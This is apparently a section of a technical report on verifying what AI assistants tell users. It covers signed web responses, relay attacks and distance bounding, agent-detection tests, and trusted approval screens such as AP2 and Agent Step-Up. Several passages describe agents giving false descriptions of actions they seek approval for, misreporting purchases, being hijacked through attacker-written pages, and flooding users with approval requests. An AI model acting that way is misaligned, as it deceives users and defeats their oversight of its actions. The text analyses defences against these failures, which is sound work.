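Users could take a newspaper's verified logo beside a summary as the newspaper's approval of the summary. This is a realistic concern, because Li and Aral found that links raise trust even when they are invalid. Young and colleagues note that validated provenance does not prove that content is true, and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. For a summary, the relevant signer is the assistant's provider, so the interface should name the provider as the summary's author and put the newspaper's mark only on text that the newspaper signed.

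### Signing each web response

C2PA suits an article that stays the same for every reader. An airline's page may depend on the visitor's country, fare or loyalty status, so signing each response is a better fit. *HTTP Message Signatures*, the standard by Backman and colleagues, already provides a format for these signatures. The airline's server would sign a hash of the page together with the time and selected parts of the request, such as the web address and a nonce from the traveller's phone.

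The result would prove that the airline sent this page in reply to this request. Outsiders could trust the signature, unlike the check values in TLS, because only the airline has the private key. The nonce would also prevent replay, which a manifest made once at publication cannot do.

| | C2PA manifest | Signed web response | Web proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to take part | Publisher | Website | Notary or proxy, but not the website |
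| When someone creates it | At publication | For each response | For each session |
| Link to the user's request | No | Yes, if the website signs parts of the request | Yes, if the assistant reveals the request |
| Record of edits and ingredients | Yes | No | No |
| Whom an outsider must trust | Publisher and certificate issuer | Website and whoever vouches for its key | Notary |

Signed responses have their own drawbacks. The private key has to be available to a server that is always online, where attackers have more chances to steal it than on a machine that signs a few articles a day. The standard also lets each application decide how to find the website's public key. And if a company between the airline and the assistant compresses or rewrites the page, the hash may no longer match.

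Like a web proof, a signed response doesn't rule out cloaking, but the airline could not deny having sent either version.

### How many publishers sign

No public count of publishers that sign text seems to exist, but the figures for images suggest that the number is small. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports on a crawl of websites, many of them news outlets, from May to July 2026. Of 6,845 images, 15 (0.22%) had a manifest. Thirteen of the manifests were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one belonged to an image that had changed after signing, which typically happens when a content delivery network recompresses the image.

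OpenAI signed six of the 15 manifests, the IPTC itself signed four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. None used a news publisher's own certificate. Most of the manifests on these sites therefore seem to be by-products of the software that made the images, rather than the result of a publisher deciding to vouch for its work.

Text is probably further behind, since its methods are newer and the Unicode dispute gives publishers a reason to wait. Some companies already sell text signing. In The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, the start-up Encypher says it can sign each sentence of an article using invisible characters. This would let an assistant prove the origin of very short quotations, but it would also make it easier to show a signed rule without its exceptions.

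A publisher gains little from signing text if no assistant checks the signature, and developers have little reason to make assistants check signatures when hardly any pages have them. For the next few years, an assistant that needs evidence about an ordinary website will therefore usually have to rely on a web proof or a stored copy.

### Preparing to replace signatures

Publishers that start signing should expect to change their algorithms, because researchers can find weaknesses in an algorithm long after people start relying on it. A large enough quantum computer could also break the signature algorithms that most websites use today. In August 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published FIPS 204 and FIPS 205, two standards for signatures designed to resist such computers.

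The ability to replace a signature matters more for articles than for logins. A login signature only has to resist forgery during the login, but a signed article may have to serve as evidence for decades. If the signature algorithm is broken in 2035, a forger could produce an article dated 2026 with a signature that looks valid.

One precaution is to sign each article with two unrelated algorithms and have validators require both signatures, so that a forger would have to break both algorithms. Another is to renew old signatures, which C2PA allows by letting a publisher add a later manifest with a new timestamp as proof that the article and its earlier manifest already existed. The new timestamp separates genuine signatures from later forgeries if it uses a sound algorithm and predates the failure of the old algorithm.

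A large archive can use a Merkle tree to renew its timestamps with little work. A newspaper could put the hashes of about a million articles and their manifests into one tree and get a single new timestamp for its root. Each article would then need only 20 additional hashes to prove that it was in the archive on that date. If the hash function were in doubt, the newspaper would have to rebuild the tree from the original articles with a new function, so it should keep the full texts and not just their hashes.

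## Relay attacks and distance bounding

A valid signature shows who signed a message, but not where the signer was or whom they thought they were dealing with. A relay attack exploits this by passing genuine messages between two honest parties, so that each wrongly believes it is dealing with the other directly. The main defence is distance bounding, which times fast challenges and replies to prove that the answering device is within a certain distance. It can protect a car key or a door card, but it depends on conditions that an AI assistant on a distant server does not meet.

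### From postal chess to bank cards

*Security of Distance-Bounding* (Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, 2017) traces relay attacks back to a puzzle that the mathematician John Conway described in 1976. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess challenges two grandmasters to games by post, playing White in one and Black in the other, and sends each grandmaster's moves to the other. The grandmasters are playing each other, so the go-between either wins one of the games or draws both.

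In 1987 Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio used the same trick against the Fiat-Shamir protocol, which lets people prove their identity without revealing a secret. They called it "mafia fraud". Adi Shamir had said of the protocol, as quoted in Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, that he could visit a Mafia-owned store a million times and the owners still couldn't pose as him. But the owners can pose as him without learning his secret, by forwarding his answers to another shop while he is at their counter.

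Drimer and Murdoch (2007), in *Keep your enemies close*, built a relay attack against British bank cards. In their scenario, Alice puts her card into a restaurant's terminal to pay for lunch. The terminal is fake and forwards messages between her card and an accomplice, who is buying a diamond ring that costs a hundred times as much. Her card responds correctly to the jeweller's terminal, she enters her PIN, and her bank pays for the ring. The attack worked on a live terminal in a shop, with the consent of the merchant and the cardholder. The UK payments association knew of no criminals using it, probably because there were easier ways to steal from cards.

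Car thieves have a stronger motive for relay attacks. A keyless car opens when it detects its key nearby, and a relay can make a key inside the owner's house seem to be next to the car. In tests that the German motoring club ADAC published in 2024, relay equipment unlocked and started 629 of 698 cars.

Encryption and signatures don't stop a relay attack, because the attacker doesn't need to read or change the messages. If the car sends a nonce, the attacker forwards it to the real key, which answers correctly. Even channel binding can succeed, since an attacker who forwards encrypted data unopened leaves a single connection with the same keys at both ends. A relay can therefore defeat a protocol that has no flaws, whereas an ordinary man in the middle normally needs a flaw to exploit. Avoine and colleagues see this as the main difference between the two attacks.

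### Timing the reply

A relay has to carry each message further than the two parties expect, and no signal travels faster than light. Suppose a door sends a challenge to a card and receives the reply after a time *t*. If the card needs a time *p* to work out its reply, the signal spent *t* − *p* travelling there and back, so the distance *d* to the card satisfies

*d* ≤ *c*(*t* − *p*)/2,

where *c* is the speed of light. The formula gives only an upper limit, because a card can always seem further away by waiting before it replies. It can't seem nearer, as long as it has to see the challenge before it can answer.

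The difficulty is knowing *p* accurately enough. An error in *p* produces an error in the distance of *c*/2 times its size.

| Uncertainty in the reply time | Uncertainty in the distance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 15 centimetres | |
| 1 microsecond | 150 metres | |
| 0.1 milliseconds | 15 kilometres | A card that takes 100 milliseconds to compute a signature, give or take 0.1% |
| 100 milliseconds | 15,000 kilometres | |
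| 3 seconds | 450,000 kilometres | The extra delay that a bank card reader accepted in Drimer and Murdoch's tests |

A door that waited for a signature could therefore not distinguish a card in the same building from one across the city. The bank card reader allowed so much time for a reply that the card could have been farther away than the Moon.

Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, solved this by keeping the slow cryptography out of the timed part. Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, summarise the method:

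1. The door picks *n* random bits, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, and the card picks its own, *R*₁ to *R*ₙ.
2. The door sends *C*₁, the card immediately replies with *R*₁, and the door records the time. They do the same for each of the other bits.
3. The card signs both lists of bits. The door checks the signature and all *n* times.

The signature can take as long as it likes, because the door times only the exchange of single bits.

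An attacker can't wait for *C*₁, send it to a distant card and bring back the answer in time. The attacker could collect the card's replies in advance by sending it guessed challenges, but the card signs the challenges it received, so a single wrong guess makes the final check fail. The chance of guessing all *n* challenges correctly is (1/2)ⁿ, or about one in a million for 20 rounds.

This version assumes that the card is honest. A dishonest card could send each *R* before the challenge arrives and so appear closer than it is, which researchers call distance fraud. In a variant for dishonest cards, the card first commits to a list of secret bits, and each reply combines the next secret bit with the challenge, so the card has to wait for the challenge before replying.

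Hancke and Kuhn wanted a protocol for very cheap cards, so they removed the final signature. The card and the door share a secret key *K*. The door sends a nonce, and both use it with *K* to compute the same two rows of *n* bits. In each round, the card answers with a bit from the row the challenge selects and deletes the corresponding bit in the other row.

An attacker who asks the card early guesses the right row half the time and gets the right bit. The rest of the time, the card has deleted the bit that the attacker needs, and a random guess is right half the time. The chance of success per round is therefore

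1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4,

and the chance of surviving *n* rounds is (3/4)ⁿ. It takes 48 rounds instead of 20 to bring this down to about one in a million. The card may also need to contribute a nonce of its own. Otherwise, an attacker who could make the card run fast enough might go through the protocol with it twice, using opposite challenges, and collect both rows.

Distance bounding requires special hardware. Hancke and Kuhn calculated that the radio signal of an ordinary contactless card can resolve distances only to about a kilometre, so they proposed ultra-wideband radio, which uses very short pulses. Carmakers have since adopted it, and the cars that resisted ADAC's relay equipment were those with ultra-wideband keys. Drimer and Murdoch built a wired distance-bounding system for bank cards. With the 32 rounds in their example, a relay attack has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding.

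### When the cardholder helps the attacker

The cardholder is a victim in mafia fraud, but in "terrorist fraud" the cardholder knowingly helps someone else pass the test without giving away the secret key.

Vaudenay's *On Modeling Terrorist Frauds* explains that this is easy in Hancke and Kuhn's design. The cardholder stays at home, computes both rows of bits and sends them to an accomplice at the door, who can then answer every challenge in time. The rows work only once and don't reveal *K*, so the accomplice needs the cardholder's help again to get in another time.

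Brands and Chaum left this problem open. Bussard and Bagga extended the Brands-Chaum scheme to deal with it in *Distance-bounding proof of knowledge protocols to avoid terrorist fraud attacks* (2004). The usual approach is to ensure that helping an accomplice once lets the accomplice succeed from then on without further help. For example, the card can compute the second row by combining the first with the key *K*, so that anyone who has both rows can work out *K*.

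That change lets an attacker between the card and the door learn one bit of the key by altering one challenge and seeing whether the door still opens. Designers can prevent this by having the card authenticate the whole exchange before the door shows the result. But a real radio link garbles some bits, so the door has to accept a few wrong answers, and a cardholder can then give an accomplice rows with a few deliberate errors that hide the key. For one protocol in which the door accepts up to 10% wrong answers, Vaudenay calculates that 76 rounds reduce an outside attacker's chance of success to about one in a million, but the same protection against a colluding cardholder takes 531 rounds.

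A traveller who delegates to an AI agent is in a similar position to this cardholder. The traveller gives the agent an access token, which lets it act in their name for a while without knowing their password. The airline receives valid credentials from someone other than the customer, just as the door receives valid answers from someone other than the cardholder. But the cardholder is deceiving the door's operator, while the airline may be happy to serve agents.

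The defence against terrorist fraud would be harmful here. If any limited help exposed the key, the traveller would have to either do everything personally or give the agent the full credential, with which a dishonest or faulty agent could do far more damage. It is better for the agent to have its own key with narrow permissions that expire.

### Why distance bounding does not suit assistants

Distance bounding is useful when location is evidence of something. For example, a key beside a car suggests that the owner wants to drive it. The airline's refund terms are the same whether the assistant's server is in Dublin or Singapore, so the server's location doesn't matter to the traveller. Proximity to the airline would also prove little, because large websites often send their pages from machines near the visitor.

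The reply time also has to be short and predictable. A card only looks up one stored bit, whereas a language model writes a whole answer. In the tests of VET, some models took several seconds longer than others to give short replies. An uncertainty of one second in the reply time makes the distance uncertain by 150,000 kilometres, almost four times around the Earth. A provider could add a chip to its server that exchanges single bits quickly, but this would only show roughly where the server was and nothing about the model's answer.

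Finally, distance bounding detects a relay by the delay it adds to a direct connection. The traveller doesn't expect a direct connection to the airline, so there is no normal time to compare with. An assistant that uses a saved copy of the page can even answer faster than the airline's website. A company that resells access to AI models is closer to a true relay, since it is supposed to forward messages unchanged. Timing doesn't help there either, because a router such as AEGIS adds only a few milliseconds to a call that takes about a second.

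These mismatches arise because a relay attacker delivers every message accurately but deceives people about who is at the other end, whereas the traveller knows they are dealing with an assistant and needs to find out whether it delivered the message accurately.

Distance bounding would also give an auditor no evidence to examine later. Hancke and Kuhn state that their protocol proves proximity only to the device that runs the clock, since anyone else would have to trust the times that device reports.

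Assistants that act in the physical world can be exceptions. If the traveller's assistant runs on a phone and unlocks a rental car, the phone's location matters and its radio chip can reply within nanoseconds, so the car should check the phone's distance as it would for any other key.

### Defences that still work without a clock

Some protections used with distance bounding do not depend on distance. The simplest are nonces, which still prevent replay, although a live relay can forward them.

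Naming the intended recipient inside the signed message can stop a live relay. If each grandmaster signed every move together with the opponent's name, the go-between could no longer pass the moves on, because each grandmaster would receive a letter that named the go-between as the opponent. Similarly, if the traveller's device signed an order naming the airline, ticket and price, another seller could not use it.

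The signer needs the right name, though. A bank card gets the payee's name from the terminal, so a fake terminal in a restaurant can give it the jeweller's name. The card would then sign a payment to the jeweller, whose terminal would accept it. Only Alice knows that she meant to pay the restaurant, so she has to see the name before the card signs. A name also doesn't help with the car, because the key is communicating with the right car but from too far away.

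Drimer and Murdoch discuss a device that would give Alice this chance. She would carry it with her and place it between her card and the shop's terminal. It would show the amount, and the payment would go through only if she pressed a button on it. A phone could do the same and also show the merchant's name, though malicious software on the phone might interfere.

Pressing the button ties Alice's approval to one payment. If she approved payments with a PIN, a thief could record it during an honest purchase and reuse it for another. The press shows that someone was at the device at that moment, as a fingerprint does with a passkey, but it doesn't show that Alice read the screen. An AI agent that can only send messages over the internet can't press the button.

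Presence can also be shown in ways that are hard to relay. In *Fortune cookies and smartphones*, Čagalja, Perković and colleagues put a secret message inside a folded piece of paper, which works with the customer's phone to protect a payment. The paper is harder to relay than a radio signal because someone has to handle it, while software can forward the signal in milliseconds. This could suit a shop or a hotel desk better than an online ticket sale, where the seller can't hand over the paper.

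### Timing tests for AI agents

Some researchers have proposed tests that tell AI agents apart from other visitors to a website. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACAPTCHA*, reverse the familiar CAPTCHA, the puzzle that is meant to admit people and keep out software. Their test is for sites that want only agents, such as social networks built for them. It works as follows:

1. The server sends a dense technical passage, 682 tokens long on average, with a question about it.
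2. The visitor has 15 seconds to return a short answer.
3. Two more rounds follow, with passages that refer back to the earlier ones.

The server measures the network delay when the visitor connects and subtracts it from the reply time. In a trial with Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6, the median reply took 7.1 seconds. Xu and colleagues estimate from published reading and typing speeds that a person would need at least 148 seconds per round just to read the passage and type the answer. They did not test any people.

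The trial's reported pass rate of 90% makes the test look more reliable than it was. The rate counts the 18 of 20 sessions in which the agent stayed within the time limit, but some sessions ended early because the agent gave a wrong answer. Twenty complete sessions would have contained 60 rounds, and the trial recorded 47, so the agent must have passed well below 90% of the sessions.

Relaying the test to a capable agent defeats it if the aim is to keep people out. The median reply left 7.9 of the 15 seconds unused, enough for a radio signal to travel to the Moon and back three times. A person anywhere on Earth could have software forward each passage to an agent, return its answers, and then take over the session. Xu and colleagues concede that they can't exclude a person whose tools pass the test in time. They argue that a chain this fast must contain a model that does all the work, which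 makes the chain an agent by their definition. That definition is reasonable, but passing the test doesn't show who will use the connection afterwards.

A relay to a person would fail because the person would be too slow. A site that wants to admit only people can't reverse the rule, because an agent can wait two minutes before it answers. As in distance bounding, response time can show that a visitor is fast enough, but not that it couldn't be faster. An agent can also forward a puzzle it can't solve to a person, and some services already solve CAPTCHAs for a fee.

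Two of the same researchers, Xu and Li, later moved away from timing. In *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), they try to distinguish agents from simple scripts, which can flood a website with junk at almost no cost. Their test also asks a question about a long passage, but it measures accuracy instead of speed. Eight language models answered 96.5% of 800 questions correctly, while two scripts using keywords and fixed patterns answered 21% and 4% correctly.

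Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents from their behaviour. They recorded 720 visits to a test shop by 12 people, several agents and several scripts, including scripts that posed as people or agents. The typical gap between requests was 3.2 seconds for agents, 0.6 for people and 0.4 for scripts. They consider such patterns unreliable because a script can easily add pauses. Four classifiers that used 40 signals, such as clicks, scrolling and browser settings, correctly identified the type of visitor in 95.8% of cases on average. The signals included timing, which improved the results by 6 to 8 percentage points, so some of that accuracy could disappear once script writers adapt.

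Forwarding the question to a language model doesn't count as cheating here, because the test is supposed to show only that a model took part. The weakness is that a visitor can use a model to pass the test and a script for everything afterwards. Xu and Li therefore want each pass to be valid only for a particular visitor and particular actions, with an expiry time and a limit on reuse. For example, a visitor couldn't use a pass for requesting one refund to submit a thousand reviews.

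Stricter limits require more tests, and each test takes an honest agent about 1,650 tokens and a few seconds. An airline might accept that overhead to protect its booking system from scripts. The traveller would gain little directly, because an agent can pass every test and still misreport the fare.

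## Showing users the action they approve

In the restaurant attack on bank cards, Alice's card approved a payment to a jeweller while she thought she was paying for lunch. The cryptography worked, but nobody showed her what she was approving. An AI agent can create the same problem when it asks permission to buy something, because it often writes the question itself. The remedy is a trusted surface, a screen drawn by non-AI code that shows the user exactly what a signature or approval will cover. Trusted surfaces work well for items, prices and payees. They protect the traveller from a wrong refund rule only if the airline includes the rule in what it signs.

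### What you see is what you sign

"What you see is what you sign" is the requirement that the data a person signs match what the screen shows them. It comes from work on digital signatures, where malicious software could display one contract and pass a different one to the signing key. The signature would be valid, and the signer would struggle to prove that they had read something else.

If *x* is the data to be signed and *D*(*x*) is what the screen shows, the requirement has three parts:

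- Trusted code computes *D*(*x*) from *x* and nothing else.
- Different data look different, so *D*(*x*) ≠ *D*(*x′*) whenever *x* ≠ *x′*.
- The signature covers *x* itself.

A payment screen that shows only a payee's name fails the second part if two payees can have the same name. The requirement doesn't ensure that anyone reads or understands the screen, so a 40-page contract in small print can meet it.

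Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point out in *Approve What, Exactly?* that the requirement fails whenever someone who benefits from a mismatch controls the display. Hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency, have their own screens for this reason. A passkey alone is not enough. It checks the website's address, but the signing device does not display what it is signing, so the user has to rely on the web page for that.

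### Dynamic linking

European payment law contains a narrower version of this requirement, called dynamic linking. As Kodathala and colleagues summarise the 2018 rules, the code that approves a remote payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either must make the code invalid. A bank could do this by computing the code as

MAC(*K*, *amount*, *payee*, *n*),

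where *K* is a secret key and *n* is a nonce. A code for paying 300 euros to the airline would then fail for 3,000 euros or for another company.

Dynamic linking does not cover what the money buys. The code would still be valid if the airline received the same 300 euros for a Light ticket instead of a flexible one. Agents also do many things besides paying. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, attacks succeeded 20% of the time when the approver saw only the payee and the amount, and 6% when the approver saw every detail. Many of the harmful details were in emails, which have no amount.

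### When the agent writes the question

Suppose the assistant asks, "Shall I buy the refundable ticket to Lisbon for 300 euros?" and the traveller presses "Approve". The assistant then sends the airline an order for a Light ticket, which is non-refundable. The traveller approved only the assistant's description of the order, and nothing ensures that the order matches it.

If a language model writes the text on the approval screen, instead of trusted code computing it from the order, this breaks the principle of "what you see is what you sign". It can also defeat the purpose of dynamic linking, because the bank's authentication code may be tied to the true amount and payee while the payer has read the agent's version of them. A loose paraphrase can mislead the payer even if the agent isn't malicious, just as it can mislead someone reading an assistant's summary of a page.

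Kodathala and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent also copies in a stranger, and describes the email accurately except for the extra recipient. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved when they saw the agent's description, and all refused when they saw a card that listed both recipients.

### Buying a ticket with AP2

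The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed, applies these ideas to shopping. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires the trusted surface to be non-agentic, which means that fixed code handles all its communication and no language model does any of its work. If the traveller is present, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The assistant picks a flight and asks the airline for a checkout, a record of the items, the price and other terms. The airline signs it, which gives a signed checkout *J*.
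2. The assistant prepares two mandates, which are records of what the user authorises. The Checkout Mandate contains *J* and its hash H(*J*). The Payment Mandate authorises the payment and contains the same hash.
3. The trusted surface displays the contents and asks the traveller to confirm, for instance with a fingerprint.
4. The trusted surface signs both mandates with the traveller's key.
5. The assistant sends the Payment Mandate to the traveller's bank or digital wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
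6. The assistant sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the airline. The airline checks that the hash matches the checkout it signed, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same checkout.
7. The airline and the processor return signed receipts.

If the assistant replaced the flexible ticket with a Light one after the traveller approved the order, the hash would no longer match and the airline would have to refuse the order. The receipt contains a hash of the corresponding mandate, so ordinary software on the traveller's phone could confirm that the airline accepted this order. That would help if the assistant later misreported the purchase.

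The bank may see only the hash of the checkout, not the items. AP2 requires a type of signature that includes a random value, so that no one can identify a purchase by hashing guesses at its contents and looking for a match.

The weakest part of the design is that AP2's *Flow Examples* allow the company behind the agent to sign with its own key instead of the traveller's. That company can also supply the trusted surface. The seller then trusts that the company's signature implies the user's consent, according to the *AP2 Mandates Extension* of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a companion standard for online shopping. In a dispute between the traveller and that company, the signature would show only that the company claimed to have the traveller's consent.

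A signature from the traveller's own key is stronger evidence, but it proves only what the key signed. AP2 describes verified mandates as evidence of what the user saw, which is true only if the trusted surface displayed them accurately. Kodathala and colleagues found that the screen in AP2's sample code shows the payee's name, which the seller chooses, while the mandate identifies the payee by a separate ID. Two different payees could therefore look the same to the user. In their tests, AP2 rejected every attempt to change a signed purchase, so the flaw was in the display, not the signatures.

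### A refund term missing from the checkout

Suppose the assistant tells the traveller that a 300 euro ticket is "fully refundable". If the airline's signed checkout includes the line "Refundable until 24 hours before departure, less a 40 euro fee", the trusted surface can show it just before the traveller pays. The traveller then reads the airline's own words and can notice the contradiction. The assistant cannot soften or shorten the line, because it doesn't write the checkout or control what the screen shows.

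The line about refunds appears only if the airline includes it. The sample checkout in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* has a field that reads "30-day returns", but AP2 leaves the contents of a checkout to the shopping standard in use. The April version of UCP's *Schema Reference* (2026) requires a checkout to include links to documents such as the terms of service, but has no field for refund terms. The version of 25 August 2026 adds an optional field for such policies. If the seller leaves it empty, UCP refers the buyer to the links.

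If the trusted surface only links to the terms, it might show the flight, the date, 300 euros and the words "Terms of service". Nothing on it would contradict the claim that the ticket is "fully refundable", and few people open links. If the traveller signs, every hash will match and every signature will verify. The mandate would then prove that the traveller approved this ticket at this price, which might help the airline more than the traveller.

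The signature also covers the address of the terms page, not its text, so the airline could change the page later without invalidating the signature. Adding a hash of the page to the checkout would tie the signature to the wording on the day of purchase, but users could still approve the purchase without reading the terms. The better solution is for airlines to fill in the refund field and for trusted surfaces to display it beside the price.

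Even then, the order could still go through if the airline changed its refund policy in the last few minutes. Before completing the order, the seller has to confirm that the checkout's ID, totals and items match the current ones, but UCP does not list refund policies among these checks. The traveller would at least have the earlier policy, signed by the airline.

AP2 notes that when the user is present, an ordinary web checkout can often replace the mandates. The assistant would fill the basket and send the traveller to the airline's own payment page. This would take the traveller little extra time and keep the assistant out of the final step.

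### Buying while the user is away

An agent can also buy something hours or days after the user has left. For example, the traveller might ask for "a refundable ticket to Lisbon when the price falls below 200 euros". Nobody can show the traveller the final checkout when they make the request, because it doesn't exist yet.

AP2 deals with this by having the traveller sign limits in advance. The assistant drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate, the trusted surface displays them, and the traveller signs them with their key. Both contain the assistant's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows. When the assistant finds a suitable ticket, it gets a signed checkout from the airline and signs the final mandates with its own key. The airline then checks the purchase against the limits in the open Checkout Mandate, and the bank or wallet checks the payment against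 those in the open Payment Mandate.

| | User present | User away |
|---|---|---|
| What the trusted surface shows | The final checkout | Limits on a future purchase |
| Who signs the final purchase | The user, or the company behind the agent | The agent |
| When the user could notice a missing refund term | Before paying | After the purchase |
| What a valid signature shows | The signer approved this checkout | The purchase is within the signed limits |

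AP2 defines only two limits for the checkout, a list of allowed sellers and a list of acceptable items. The Payment Mandate can add a budget. No limit covers refunds, so nothing the traveller signs corresponds to the word "refundable" in their request. If the list of acceptable items includes Light tickets, the agent can buy one for 180 euros and pass every check.

The traveller could avoid this by approving only the item IDs of flexible tickets, which works as long as the airline doesn't change the refund rule behind an ID. The screen also has to identify the items reliably. The assistant drafts both an ID and a title for each entry in the list, but the airline checks only the ID. If the assistant put the title "Flexible" beside the ID of a Light ticket, a trusted surface that displayed only titles would mislead the traveller, even though it contains no AI.

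Developers can define new limits, such as "the cancellation fee is at most 50 euros". Each limit needs a name, a data format and a rule for checking it, and the airline has to publish its fee as a number that software can compare. This would work well for refund fees, but someone would need to persuade airlines to support it.

As a fallback, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows a seller that is unsure whether it can meet the user's needs to bring the user back to confirm. An airline could do this whenever a request mentions refunds, but it profits from the sale, so the traveller shouldn't count on it to interrupt. It would be safer for the agent's own software to stop the purchase. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests having fixed code check each final mandate before the agent's key signs it. The same code could block the signature for any ticket whose checkout has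 no refund policy.

Kodathala and colleagues found that unless the company using AP2 kept a running total, two payments that were each below the budget could both pass even if together they exceeded it.

### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

Mastercard worked with Google to develop a related framework called Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, describes it as complementary to AP2. AP2 sets out how a user's permission passes between agents, sellers and banks, while Verifiable Intent sets out how to prove what the user permitted. It links the user to a key, records the limits the user set, and lets each company see only the parts it needs. For example, a bank could check the budget without learning the destination.

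Verifiable Intent can make the traveller's signed limits easier to prove, but it doesn't add to them. If they don't mention refunds, the proof won't cover refunds.

Google and Mastercard have contributed both designs to the FIDO Alliance, which announced two working groups on 28 April 2026, as PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports. Representatives of CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the group on how users delegate actions to agents, and representatives of Mastercard and Visa chair the group on payments. Competitors are writing the rules together, which makes sellers more likely to adopt them.

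The work is still at an early stage. The latest version of AP2 seems to be 0.2. UCP's August 2026 version builds on it, and Kodathala and colleagues tested it in October. According to UCP, AP2 version 0.2 gives two inconsistent rules about which signature algorithms sellers may use.

### When an approval protects the user

Most agents ask for approval without anything like AP2. Kodathala and colleagues propose that an approval protects an action only if someone who has taken over the agent cannot produce the approval, and only if the approval covers exactly the action the software then carries out.

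A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat fails on the first part, because the agent controls the chat. A one-time code sent to the user's phone fails on the second, because the code isn't tied to any particular action. A pop-up on the phone can also fail on the second part if the agent wrote its text.

They then examined ten agent runtimes, the software on which developers build agents, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. They ran tests on nine and inspected the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One of the nine had no approval feature, and some measurements were possible on only part of the rest:

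- **Changes after approval.** Of eight approval features, three carried out only the approved action. Four allowed something to alter the action after the user had approved it. The last resisted most changes, but not those by someone who could edit its stored sessions.
- **Reuse.** In five of seven, one approval could trigger the action twice if someone restored an earlier saved state.
- **Repeated requests.** None of seven limited how many approvals an agent could request in one run. In five runtimes, a single turn by the model produced 20 requests.
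- **Records.** None appeared to produce a signed record that an outsider could verify.

These results describe the runtimes' defaults. A careful company can add the missing protections, so its product may be safer than the runtime it is built on. The audit left out Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor because they are proprietary. Still, the audit shows that an "Approve" button is weak evidence of control unless the user knows how the developer built it.

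### How much a trusted card helps

Kodathala and colleagues built a system called Agent Step-Up (ASU) to measure what each protection contributes. The agent sends its proposed action to a gateway on a separate machine. The gateway puts the action into a standard form Δ and computes the hash H(Δ). It then builds a card from Δ and shows it on the user's phone, where a passkey signs a value that depends on the hash and a nonce. Finally, the gateway carries out the stored Δ and ignores any later version from the agent. The card lists every recipient, makes hidden characters visible, and puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted.

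Tying the approval to the action had the clearest effect. All four tested ways of changing or reusing an action after approval succeeded every time when the approval covered only the session, but never against ASU.

They tested the card separately on 609 combinations of an ordinary task and an attack in which the agent gave a false description. The approvers were either simulated people or 15 current language models. The language models reviewed a smaller set of 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests.

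| Measure | Agent's description | Trusted card |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded when the simulated approver compared the text with the task | 54% | 3% |
| Attacks that succeeded when the simulated approver believed the agent's words | 54% | 54% |
| Attacks that the language models refused | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless requests that the language models refused | 0% | 16% |

The remaining 3% were actions that ASU's settings allowed without asking anyone. The second row shows that a card doesn't help people who read only the agent's explanation. When the researchers removed the explanation from the card, the success rate for this approver fell from 54% to 5%. Removing it made almost no difference to the language models, but it is probably wise for human users, since the people in Irons and colleagues' experiment who read an AI's explanation missed most of the AI's wrong answers.

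The jump from 30% to 98% comes mainly from giving the models the facts. In many attacks, the agent's description contained no sign of anything wrong, so no approver could have caught them from the description alone. The card was less effective when the false detail was visible but plausible, with the models refusing 88% of those attacks. The traveller could face the same difficulty with two fares that have similar names.

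The 16% false refusal rate was mostly caused by the test's design. The researchers had replaced the text of emails and files with placeholders, which appeared on the card but not in the agent's description. Of the 103 refusals of harmless requests, 88 cited the placeholder. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%.

Using a phone as a second device had no measurable benefit in the experiment. A trusted card on the agent's own computer gave the same result as the phone in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. However, none of the attacks tampered with that computer's display, which is the kind of attack a phone could protect against. A phone is still worthwhile if malicious software might control the computer, or if the user needs a signed record to show someone else.

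Without limits, an agent that kept asking for approval always got it eventually. ASU allows one open request per session and six requests a minute, and locks the agent out after three refusals, but repeated-request attacks still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. This is less worrying for a ticket, which should need only one approval, than for an agent that works all day and asks permission dozens of times.

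None of these tests used human subjects. The researchers simulated the approvers and assumed how often they would overlook a difference, such as 20% of the time for a small change in an email address. The comparisons between designs are therefore more reliable than the percentages, but neither shows how often a hurried traveller would notice the words "Light fare" on a card.

### A card for actions in a web browser

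AP2 and ASU need to receive the order as structured data. Many agents instead operate a web browser and click the same buttons as a person, on pages that an attacker may have written. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, present a trusted card for this situation. It works in four steps:

1. Before the agent submits a form, fixed code reads the recipient, the amount and the destination from the form itself, and not from the label on the button.
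2. The code marks the action as risky if the user never mentioned the recipient or the amount, or if the task didn't call for submitting anything.
3. The browser shows these details in its own window frame, which the web page cannot alter, and makes "Deny" the most prominent choice.
4. As the request leaves the browser, the code compares it with what the user approved and stops it if the recipient or amount has changed.

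They tested it on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks with five language models. With no confirmation, 78% of the attacks succeeded. An ordinary confirmation that repeated the button's label reduced this only to 72%, while the card reduced it to 0%. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without any confirmation.

The approver was again simulated and refused every action that the card marked as risky, so the 0% shows that the software flagged the attacks on these test pages. A person might approve a flagged action anyway, especially after several false alarms. The 72% for ordinary confirmations also depends on how the researchers modelled the user, although a person would probably not spot a disguised payment from the label "Save draft".

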